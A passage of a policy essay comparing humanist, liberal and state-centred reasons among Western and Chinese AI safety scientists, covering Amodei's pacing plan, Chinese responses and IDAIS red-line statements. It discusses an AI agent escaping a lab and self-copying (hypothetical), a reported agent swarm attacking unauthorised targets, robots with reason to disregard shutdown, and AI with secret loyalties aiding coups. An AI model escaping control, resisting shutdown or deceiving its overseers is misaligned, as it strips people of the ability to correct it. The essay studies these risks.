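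Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) reports that in late March CAST and several Chinese scientific groups announced a boycott of a leading AI conference, which had cited an American sanctions list to bar certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. CoinGeek, a technology news site, identifies the conference as NeurIPS and adds that the restriction also covered peer review. Xinhua quotes the groups as saying that such politicisation undermines openness and equality in science.

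The initiative doesn't mention NeurIPS. The dispute was an obvious example of "academic barriers" two weeks before the societies used the phrase, but a document endorsed by 16 societies may have been in preparation for longer than that. The dispute and the initiative share a subject and probably a mood, but the timing doesn't prove that the boycott caused the initiative.

Many Western scientists would agree that a conference should judge a paper by its contents and not by its author's employer. The societies' defence of sovereignty is harder to reconcile with that principle. An American organiser could answer that it was obeying its own country's law, and the 2023 Initiative demands respect for national law. The societies could still say the organiser was wrong, but only by appealing to a standard of scientific openness that overrides national law. They would then have to apply that standard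 to Chinese rules that restrict what researchers may publish or discuss.

### What Western researchers ask of governments

Western AI safety researchers generally accept state power in this field, since most of their proposals need a strong state to license developers, demand tests or stop a dangerous project. A declaration by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government describes the state's duty as strongly as any Chinese official does. The Chinese version is *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), from The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. The declaration calls protecting citizens the first duty of government and rejects the claim that states cannot or should not regulate AI.

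The declaration's signatories also count governments among the dangers. They write that militaries are putting commercial AI into weapons too early, and that AI is contributing to mass surveillance and the erosion of civil liberties. They want transparency, accountability and a wider definition of AI safety that includes AI's social and political effects. Because the signatories include former politicians, the declaration is only indirect evidence of what Western researchers think. Still, it shows that people can ask a state to do more while trusting it less, though liberal arguments for distrusting state power go much further.

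In the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of leading AI companies argued that people inside the companies were among the few who could hold them to account as long as governments lacked effective oversight. They asked for anonymous ways to report dangers to the board, a regulator and an independent organisation, and for protection from retaliation if they went public after those channels had failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

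Chinese scientists have supported part of this programme. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024), whose first author was Bengio. They and their Western colleagues asked regulators to require incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. This is better evidence of agreement than a general appeal for safety, because whistleblower protection would give employees a claim against a powerful employer.

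In both documents, though, the typical employer is a company and the government receives the warning. A Chinese scientist can support such a system without accepting any check on the state, whereas a Western scientist would usually expect courts, legislators and journalists to provide one. Western practice is less consistent than this expectation suggests. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a government would have most reason to hide an accident.

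### An accident in a state laboratory

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a state laboratory and copies itself onto the computers of a hospital in a neighbouring country. The staff delete every copy they can find, and nobody seems to have come to harm. The ministry that owns the laboratory orders everyone to keep quiet. Several other laboratories at home and abroad are using the same training method.

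The government has the first duty to speak. To protect its own citizens, it must at least warn the other domestic laboratories, though it could do so in secret. A responsible major country would also tell the neighbour, whose hospital may still have a copy of the agent. After Chernobyl, states agreed in a 1986 convention to notify one another promptly of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. China is a party to that convention, but AI has no equivalent. Xiao proposes emergency contact points between governments, partly because a country may mistake another's technical failure for an attack and retaliate. That risk gives even a government that cares only about its own security a reason to disclose a failure.

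The ministry could cite non-interference to refuse foreign inspectors, but the neighbour could also cite it, replying that an uninvited AI agent in a hospital is itself a violation of sovereignty. If both countries belonged to WAICO, the neighbour could ask for consultations, unless the laboratory was military, which would put the accident outside the organisation's remit.

The researcher who discovered the escape should report it to her superiors, but they are hiding it. In China, her best hope may be a scientist with access to the top leadership. Someone in Zheng's or Xue's position could bypass the ministry and raise the matter with the leadership directly, which might work faster than a newspaper article. An adviser who heard of the accident would have a strong duty to do so, since few other people could. If the leadership itself ordered the silence, this channel fails, and anyone who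 believes that only the state may check the state has no one left to tell.

Someone who thinks people have a right to know about dangers to them would say the researcher may now warn the hospital, foreign colleagues or the public. She doesn't need to publish the model or the details of its escape, only enough for others to protect themselves. She would take a grave risk, because Chinese law on state secrets covers science and technology. A researcher in an American or British defence laboratory could also go to prison for disclosing classified information. He might have an inspector or a parliamentary committee to turn to first, but those can fail as well. After the 1957 fire at Windscale, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs, Harold Macmillan's government withheld the full inquiry report, and the public could not read it for thirty years.

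The scientists' shared beliefs about AI make it hard for either side to defend silence. If a training method has produced one escape, it may produce another, and laboratories that don't know about the danger can't prevent it. That is reason enough to inform other experts, whatever one thinks of individual rights. That reason doesn't settle whether the public must be told too, particularly once the danger seems to have passed. For a shared principle to guide action, scientists would have to agree on what the researcher may do after her own government has forbidden her to speak.

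China has faced this problem in medicine. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, wrote to the media that the government was understating the number of SARS cases in the city. Later that month the leadership removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and for a time the Chinese press treated Jiang as a hero. The following year the authorities detained him over another letter, in which he asked the Party to reassess its suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

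## Humanist and liberal reasons among Western researchers

Western AI safety researchers use both humanist and liberal reasons, which people who speak of "Western values" in AI tend to treat as the same. Humanist reasons concern the survival, agency and dignity of all human beings. Liberal reasons concern individual rights, democratic consent and limits on concentrated power, which the OECD and EU texts on human-centred AI also partly address. Jiang Yanyong could have defended his letter about SARS on humanist grounds, by saying that lives were at stake whoever governed, or on liberal grounds, by saying that citizens are entitled to know what their government is hiding from them. Both kinds of reason can support the same safety rules, but they can lead to very different conclusions about China.

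### "Members of the species Man"

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the best-known humanist appeal by scientists, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its signatories asked scientists to meet and assess the danger from weapons of mass destruction. They spoke "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as members of a species that might not survive. They knew that most readers had strong feelings about the struggle between communism and its opponents, and asked them to set those feelings aside.

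The two men argued that a nuclear war would kill supporters of both systems, so people didn't have to settle which system was better before working to prevent one. Neither man claimed that the systems were equally good. One of the signatories, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist. When about thirty scientists met at Pugwash in Nova Scotia two years later, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan came from Peking University.

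In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash. He had some reason to pick a flattering comparison, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue. The comparison is still a good one for loss of control. Every nuclear weapon has an owner who might gain by using it, whereas an AI system that has escaped control threatens its owner and everyone else.

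In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence humanist statement on AI. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi also signed, as did Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who now wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Zhang, Zeng and Amodei could all sign because the statement doesn't specify who should act or what they may do to others in the process.

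### Stuart Russell's case for a machine that defers

Stuart Russell (no relation to Bertrand in this story except in outlook) has turned the humanist concern for human agency into a proposal for designing machines, the assistance game that Zeng Yi and his colleagues found too reliant on human guidance. He set out the reasoning behind it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, and his argument begins with what goes wrong when they do:

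1. People can't write down everything they care about, so any fixed objective leaves something out.
2. A capable machine will sacrifice whatever the objective omits. It will also resist correction, because a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off.
3. The machine's only aim should therefore be to satisfy human preferences, which it has to learn from what people do, including their attempts to stop it.
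4. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out the last step mathematically. In an invented example, a household robot is deciding whether to sell its owner's old car. It estimates a 60 percent chance that she would be pleased, worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, worth −10. Selling without asking is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and she agrees only to a sale she wants, it gains 10 in six cases out of ten and loses nothing in the others, so asking is worth 6 on average.

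If *U* is the value of the action to the person, acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U*. Asking her first is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because she blocks the action whenever *U* is negative. This is never less than E[*U*] or 0, the value of doing nothing.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good its owner's judgment is. A robot that is certain its owner wants the sale gains nothing by asking her. If she gives the wrong answer more than 40 percent of the time in this example, the robot does better by ignoring her. A superintelligence might well decide that people are wrong that often about things it understands better than they do. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a robot can also have reason to disregard a shutdown command if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about what people value.

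The proposal is humanist because the machine defers to people whether or not they are wise, virtuous or elected. A laboratory in Beijing could adopt it as easily as one in Berkeley. But the proof covers a robot with only one owner, who controls its off switch. Russell thinks a machine should take everybody's preferences into account, and such a machine may have to act against the wishes of the person who controls the switch.

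### Who holds the switch

The liberal reason for AI safety starts from the fear that the people who control AI may be the danger. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues for protecting democracy and human rights as well as humanity's existence. It treats democracy both as something AI could destroy and as a safety measure.

Governments could use AI to strengthen their hold on power, for example by watching what citizens do and say. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI’s catastrophic outcomes* summarises Bengio's view that democracy is valuable in itself but fragile, and that democratic states have turned authoritarian before. He sees the essence of democracy as everyone having a voice, which requires decentralised power with checks and balances.

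He argues that democracy is a safety measure because an autocrat whom nobody can contradict is more likely to act on a mistaken belief with great confidence, and is likely to care more about staying in power than about risks to his own people or to humanity. Autocracies would therefore be more likely to make unsafe choices about powerful AI. This is a causal belief, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Chinese government's silence about SARS supports it. But in the incident that alarmed Amodei most in 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. A free press and an elected parliament can't correct a company's mistake if they don't know about it.

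Bengio fears the concentration of power in companies and individuals as well as states. *AI's High Stakes Risks for Democracy*, in the Journal of Democracy, quotes him as writing that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have "a level of power never before seen in human history". His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had already listed the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a small, unrepresentative group among the harms he had discussed in earlier years. In 2026 he told Transformer that AI could also help create or preserve monopolies, and that such questions of power get less attention than they deserve.

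*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examines how AI could make it easier to seize a country. Doing so has always required many helpers, such as soldiers, police and officials, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do these jobs, those refusals will no longer matter. The three researchers are most worried about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty built in, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with a coup, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best systems. The risk is not specific to autocracies, since an elected president or the head of an AI company could also attempt such a coup.

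Better alignment doesn't remove this danger, just as it doesn't with the obedient censored chatbot, and it could give operators who want a coup a more reliable tool. A machine can refuse their order and still let them switch it off, so refusing is compatible with Russell's deference. But the same operators can retrain it until it stops refusing. Someone outside the group has to be able to inspect the system and overrule its owners, and deciding who is a question of government as well as engineering.

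The same problem comes up in the design of regulation. A state could reduce the risk of a race by licensing only one laboratory, closely monitored by a regulator, to build the most powerful systems. Someone who cares only about human survival might consider this the safest arrangement available, but a person with Bengio's worries would ask who appoints the regulator and what happens if the laboratory's owner wins the next election.

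### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Some people in the AI safety field go further and argue that democracies have to stay ahead of China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI shifted to China in particular around 2021 and 2022. Policy thinkers began to describe China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and gain a strategic advantage by building AGI first.

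Amodei has made this case for years. In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the incoming Trump administration that it could secure a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world", and called for strong export controls to protect it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) approvingly describes a more ambitious version. Democracies would use their lead to offer autocracies the benefits of AI in return for peace, and then use AI to get past the censors, until the Chinese people themselves brought about democratic reform. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to change China's government.

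Amodei had also warned about the dangers of an AI race, and in 2025 ChinaTalk asked him how the two positions fit together. He replied that they aren't really opposed. He argued that if the United States and China are evenly matched, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going and nothing to hold it back, while a clear lead gives the country in front some room to be careful.

The argument has become more urgent since. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He therefore wants companies to slow the growth in their models' abilities, though not to stop training. The plan has three steps:

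- AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to their work. Anthropic has committed to this already.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

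China limits how far companies can go in the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains Amodei's reasoning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine extra months on safety before Chinese projects drew level. A longer lead would allow more time, so Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them. He predicts that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

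He gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-controlled drones. The first reason could worry a humanist of any nationality, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which he describes OpenAI's swarm and concedes that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second reason is the liberal one, and it would still apply however careful Chinese engineers were.

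Anthropic's policies rest on the same premise. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" because whoever leads can shape the rules, and adds that a lead would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for the company, told the US Senate that since September 2025 it had barred use of its models from China and by majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. As he describes it, the rule depends on location and ownership, so it would also exclude an AI safety researcher in Beijing.

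### The Chinese objections

The essay appeared on a Saturday, and Chinese officials responded within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. A foreign ministry spokesman warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026).

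ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that an editorial in the Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's development first and negotiate afterwards. The editorial also claims that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. This claim has some merit, because an isolated laboratory may repeat a dangerous mistake that other laboratories have already made and understood.

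*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in People's Daily, carried more specific complaints from experts whom the Global Times interviewed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that Anthropic was protecting itself against cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots with AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that companies have an incentive to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure". He added that long-term risks should be taken seriously. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it.

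The commercial motive is plausible but doesn't refute the argument, since Amodei could profit from a policy that is also right. Restraining a rival while negotiating with it isn't strictly contradictory either, and the United States and the Soviet Union did both for decades. Xiang's objection is stronger if he means that the offer is a poor one, because China would slow down along with everyone else and stay behind during the slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom KPBS quotes, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while one side restricts the other's access to computing power.

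The newspaper chose the experts and the question, so the answers don't show how Chinese scientists generally see Amodei. In the published remarks, none of the three experts disputes that China is an autocracy or defends its government's use of AI. They object to the motive, the exaggeration and the exclusion. Some people on each side count the other's government among the dangers of AI. The Chinese state security minister's article on AI risks, published the same weekend, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could use AI against China's infrastructure.

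### Western arguments for cooperation

Several Western writers share Amodei's low opinion of the Chinese government but reject his conclusion. Bengio told Transformer that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest", because each wants the others to follow some rules. He compared it to the management of nuclear risks, which did not require the two sides to approve of each other's politics.

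Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that even talking about an AI race does harm, because it makes opponents more suspicious and dialogue harder. They also warned that a real race would tempt laboratories to cut corners on safety, and that the winner might hold an alarming amount of power. This last concern is a liberal objection to democracies seeking a lead in AI.

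Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it would be leading in. A country may have the best model on a mathematics test and still have fewer robots, factories or engineers. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei writes that AI systems may escape human control but assumes they will obey the state when he discusses China. An overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous, since Beijing might think its chance to act was disappearing and act while it still could.

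*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more willing to accept political risk. It would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people know how to make it safe. It argues from the fact that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and it concedes that such an agreement would forgo useful AI and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk". The humanist reason for accepting that risk is that extinction is permanent, while a bad government can eventually fall. Liberals can answer that AI might make a tyranny permanent by replacing the human helpers who used to desert it. If that is possible, both losses could be irreversible, and the choice depends heavily on how likely each one is.

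Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that the "free world" should win the AI race but disputes that safety endangers its lead. The post estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power, a lead of one to two years, and finds the cost of safety rules too small to matter by comparison. This counters the objection that regulation would let China win, but it doesn't support a delay of several years, which would use up the lead.

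### What each premise implies for a colleague in Beijing

Under the humanist premise, a computer scientist at Tsinghua has the same standing as one in Montreal, because both belong to the species at risk. Neither has to answer for a government before the other will listen. The premise that democracies should keep the lead in AI makes their positions unequal, even without any hostility to the Tsinghua scientist. She works at a state university, and her results may strengthen the state that a policy based on this premise is meant to hold back.

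| | Human survival | Limits on power | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feared outcome | Nobody can stop the AI | A few people use AI to escape every check | An autocracy overtakes the democracies |
| Who might cause it | Any developer | Any government or company, including American ones | Mainly the Chinese state |
| A scientist at Tsinghua | An equal with the same stake | An equal living under a government with too few checks | A possible partner inside a rival's system |
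| More chips for her laboratory | Depends on what it builds | Depends on who can inspect the use | No |

The middle column matters because the case for a democratic lead in AI doesn't follow from liberal values alone. To support it, someone who wants to limit power also has to believe that a lead in AI is decisive, that the leading countries will stay democratic, and that their companies will spend the extra time on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has doubts about the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection to the San Francisco industry is as liberal as anything in Amodei's essay.

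Amodei distinguishes the Chinese state from its people, who he has written would be the most likely victims of its repression. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, quotes this remark but argues that he still treats China as an existential threat and not as a country of people with the same desires and fears as anyone else. The essay describes them as part of a "human family" that has to work through international institutions. Amodei could reply that Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that uses AI against them, and that an appeal to common humanity doesn't protect them from it.

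### How Bengio holds both reasons

Bengio holds both the humanist and the liberal reason without adopting the democratic lead as his main strategy. He fears that nobody, or only a very few people, will control superhuman AI, and both fears lead him to oppose leaving it to whoever builds it first. In the 2023 essay he proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. He wanted several because a single one might fail or abuse its power. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* reports that he made a similar proposal to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, again warning about power in the hands of a few companies.

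On China, he seems to separate what an agreement has to achieve from his other beliefs. He can think that autocracies are more likely to make reckless decisions and still want a treaty with one, since a reckless government is the kind one would want bound by rules. Such a treaty would need to rely on inspection rather than trust. But he can't easily write his liberal reason into a text that Tsinghua deans will sign.

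Amodei also holds both reasons, but he puts them in a different order. He wants democracies to coordinate first, then approach China from a position of strength, while Bengio has been meeting Chinese scientists since 2023. Bengio signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

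### Researchers who use neither

Much Western safety research relies on neither humanist nor liberal reasons. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Amodei as first author, is a standard example. He and his colleagues, then at Google, Berkeley, Stanford and OpenAI, defined their subject as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Their main example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or that covers up a mess it was supposed to remove. Chinese and Western engineers could work together to fix that robot simply because it doesn't work, without mentioning humanity or democracy.

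Other researchers reason from the welfare of all beings that can suffer or flourish, which may include animals and perhaps future machines. For them, human survival matters a great deal but isn't all that matters, so the 1955 appeal to "the species Man" is too narrow. Their view is partly similar to Zeng Yi's, though few of them reached it through the idea of harmony.

A third group justifies limits on AI as a bargain between rivals. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get limits that bind both countries. *Contain and verify*, an essay on the endgame of the competition, starts from a similar problem. In one reader's summary, even if America builds powerful AI first, China or somebody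 else could still build it later, so both countries need limits that they can check. A government could accept either argument out of self-interest, without taking a view on whether its rival's scientists are equals or its rival's citizens are free.

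## What the joint statements say in English and in Chinese

The five IDAIS statements contain what Bengio, Russell and the Tsinghua deans could all agree to sign. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text the original (原文) and the later Chinese versions official translations. Differences between the English and Chinese therefore most likely come from a translator's choices rather than from negotiation between the two groups.

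A difference between the English and Chinese wording matters if someone could follow one version while breaking the other. Only a few of the differences matter in this way.

| Meeting | Stated danger | Value invoked | Who has a duty | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Terrorists misuse AI, or AI escapes human control | Survival of humanity, and a share in AI's benefits | Governments and developers | Register powerful models, set red lines, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
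| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Survival of humanity | Regulators and developers | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Misuse and loss of control, with no science yet to prevent them | Safety as a global public good | Mainly states | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI deceives its makers and escapes control | Human well-being | Developers and the international community | Safety tests, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe |
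| London, April 2026 | Terrorists, criminals and individuals use AI for cyber and biological attacks | Security of society and public health | States, above all the US and China, and developers | Tests before release, restricted access, screening of DNA orders |

### Oxford, phrase by phrase

CHAI published the first statement in both languages. These are the phrases whose translation is worth a second look:

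| English | Chinese | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| a global public good | 全球的共同利益 | a global common interest |
| existing institutions | 现有的社会机制 | existing social mechanisms |
| appropriate norms and values | 社会规范与价值观 | social norms and values |
| may pose an existential risk | 将……构成生存性风险 | will pose an existential risk |
| to regulators' satisfaction | 以获得监管机构的批准 | in order to obtain the regulators' approval |
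| share in its benefits | 共享人工智能发展成果 | share the fruits of AI development |
| careless actors | 不负责任的参与者 | irresponsible participants |
| unacceptable risks to humanity | 为全人类带来不可容忍的风险 | intolerable risks to all humankind |

The last two rows are ordinary translation. "Irresponsible" is a little harsher than "careless", but nobody would act differently because of it.

In economics, a "public good" is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Such goods tend to go unfunded. If a safety project costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries, a country that paid for it alone would lose $7 billion, so each waits for another to pay. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $1 billion and receives $3 billion in benefits. Calling safety a public good is therefore an argument for making everyone contribute.

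The ten countries have a "common interest" (共同利益) in the project whether or not anyone pays, so the Chinese noun does not convey the argument. The rest of the sentence still conveys most of it, because in both languages the signatories ask for public and private investment and for wide sharing of advances in safety. The translation also has a precedent in the Chinese title of UNESCO's 2015 report on education, which used 全球共同利益 for "global common good". The difference probably has no practical effect.

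The English sentence warns that even aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions", which is the closest the Oxford text comes to Bengio's liberal worry about power. An English reader thinks of courts, parliaments and newspapers. The translator wrote "social mechanisms", which could mean anything from a labour market to a pension scheme, instead of using the Chinese word for organisations (机构) or the one for systems of rules (制度). Suppose a government replaces its judges with obedient software that settles cases quickly and consistently. The English warning applies because the judges have lost their power, but a Chinese reader could argue that the Chinese warning doesn't, because the mechanism for settling disputes now works better. The English wording isn't purely liberal, though, since a ruling party is also an existing institution and would welcome a warning against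 destabilising it.

The signatories also want advanced AI aligned with its designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values". The word "appropriate" leaves open who judges, but it allows people to object that the prevailing norms are wrong. The Chinese version says "social norms", which means whatever norms a society has. Suppose custom in some country requires a wife to have her husband's permission to open a bank account. A bank's AI that refuses her without it meets the Chinese requirement, but a critic could say it fails the English one. The Chinese government's 2023 rules on generative AI also prescribe values, requiring content to reflect "core socialist values". Of the differences in the Oxford text, this one could do the most harm in a rule.

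The Chinese text is stronger than the English in two places. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version says it "will" (将). The Chinese wording still describes a risk and doesn't predict extinction. The English version also says developers "should" satisfy a regulator that their systems won't cross a red line, whereas the Chinese version says they "must" prove this to get approval, a step the English version doesn't require.

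"The fruits of AI development" sounds official, since Hu Jintao's definition of people-centred development also promised everyone a share in the fruits, but it is also normal Chinese for "benefits" in a text about technology. The website of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives a second Chinese rendering of the opening sentence, with "unacceptable" for "intolerable" and "humanity" for "all humankind". Two translators rendered the same sentence differently, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single word.

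### The five red lines

The scientists had asked in Oxford for red lines without naming any. They named five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and described the list as incomplete:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building new systems of similar or greater ability also counts.
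- **Power seeking.** No AI should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons.** No AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

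Most of these lines limit a machine's abilities as well as its actions. A model that can copy itself crosses the first line even if it has never done so. Developers therefore need to test for the ability, because a model's past behaviour can't show that it complies. The line on power seeking is the exception because it limits actions, and the word "unduly" means that someone has to decide how much influence a machine should have.

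Four of the five lines concern what AI does by itself. A ministry or company that used AI to enlarge its own power would not cross the second line, on power, because people would hold that power. A state's hackers might not cross the fourth, on cyberattacks, if they directed every step of an AI-assisted attack. The line on deception protects designers and regulators, so a chatbot that misled the public on its owner's instructions would not cross it. The wording thus avoids nearly every case in which somebody worried about concentrated power and somebody loyal to a strong state would disagree. Only the weapons line also restrains people, partly through treaties that China, the United States and the European countries had already joined.

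The enforcement plan is bolder than the list. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They would also need ways to stop dangerous models from being distributed and operated. Developers would have to show that their systems do not cross the lines, using thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also propose giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit finds that its regulations meet global standards.

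That proposal is hard to reconcile with the principle that each country chooses its own way of governing AI, which China's scientific societies endorsed two years later. A foreign auditor would judge how a country governs AI, and the country's trade would depend on the result. The US government would find this no easier to accept than the Chinese government would. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi all signed the proposal, as did Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister.

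The best-known passage says that coordination between scientists and governments helped to avert thermonuclear war "in the depths of the Cold War". The Chinese version on the IDAIS website describes the Cold War at its "fiercest" (最激烈) and uses "cooperation" (合作) instead of "coordination". "Cooperation" sounds friendlier, since enemies can coordinate without liking each other, but both words describe what the Americans and Soviets did about nuclear weapons.

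According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the group presented the statement the next day. The group also met chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and the organisers had every reason to report it. Six months later, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin made the larger claim that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. He is in a better position than most to know, but he convened the meetings and gave no example.

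### "Public good" from Venice to Chinese diplomacy

The English title of the Venice text is *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The official Chinese translation, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), is titled "Venice Consensus of the International Dialogue on AI Safety". This title omits "public good", but the first paragraph uses the economists' term for it, 公共产品, where the Oxford version had "common interest". Tsinghua AIR also put the term in its headline. The Chinese side evidently had no objection to the exact term, whatever the reason for the earlier wording.

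Chinese diplomacy also uses 公共产品 for things that China, as a great power, provides to other countries, above all the Belt and Road programme of loans and infrastructure. China's 2025 action plan on AI went further and called AI itself an international public good. AI doesn't meet the economists' definition, because the owner of a model can cut off a customer and the owner of chips can refuse to sell them. Preventing a global catastrophe does meet it, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit. A safety technique is somewhere in between, since a laboratory can keep it secret, and this is presumably why the scientists keep asking for it to be shared.

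The Venice signatories infer from the term that states should work towards global governance and treat safety as a field of scientific cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition".

The Venice signatories also explain how a red line would work in practice, which they had left fairly open in Beijing. It takes several steps:

1. Scientists agree on the red line, for example that no system may copy itself without permission.
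2. They set an early-warning threshold below it, a level of ability at which a model may be getting close.
3. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing.
4. The developer of a model above it has to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.
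5. After release, automatic checks test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if somebody runs it in conditions it wasn't meant for.

As the signatories note, engineers who build bridges or reactors work in a similar way. The fourth step is the weak point, because in 2024 nobody had a method for making such an argument about an advanced AI. The signatories acknowledge that the necessary science does not exist yet.

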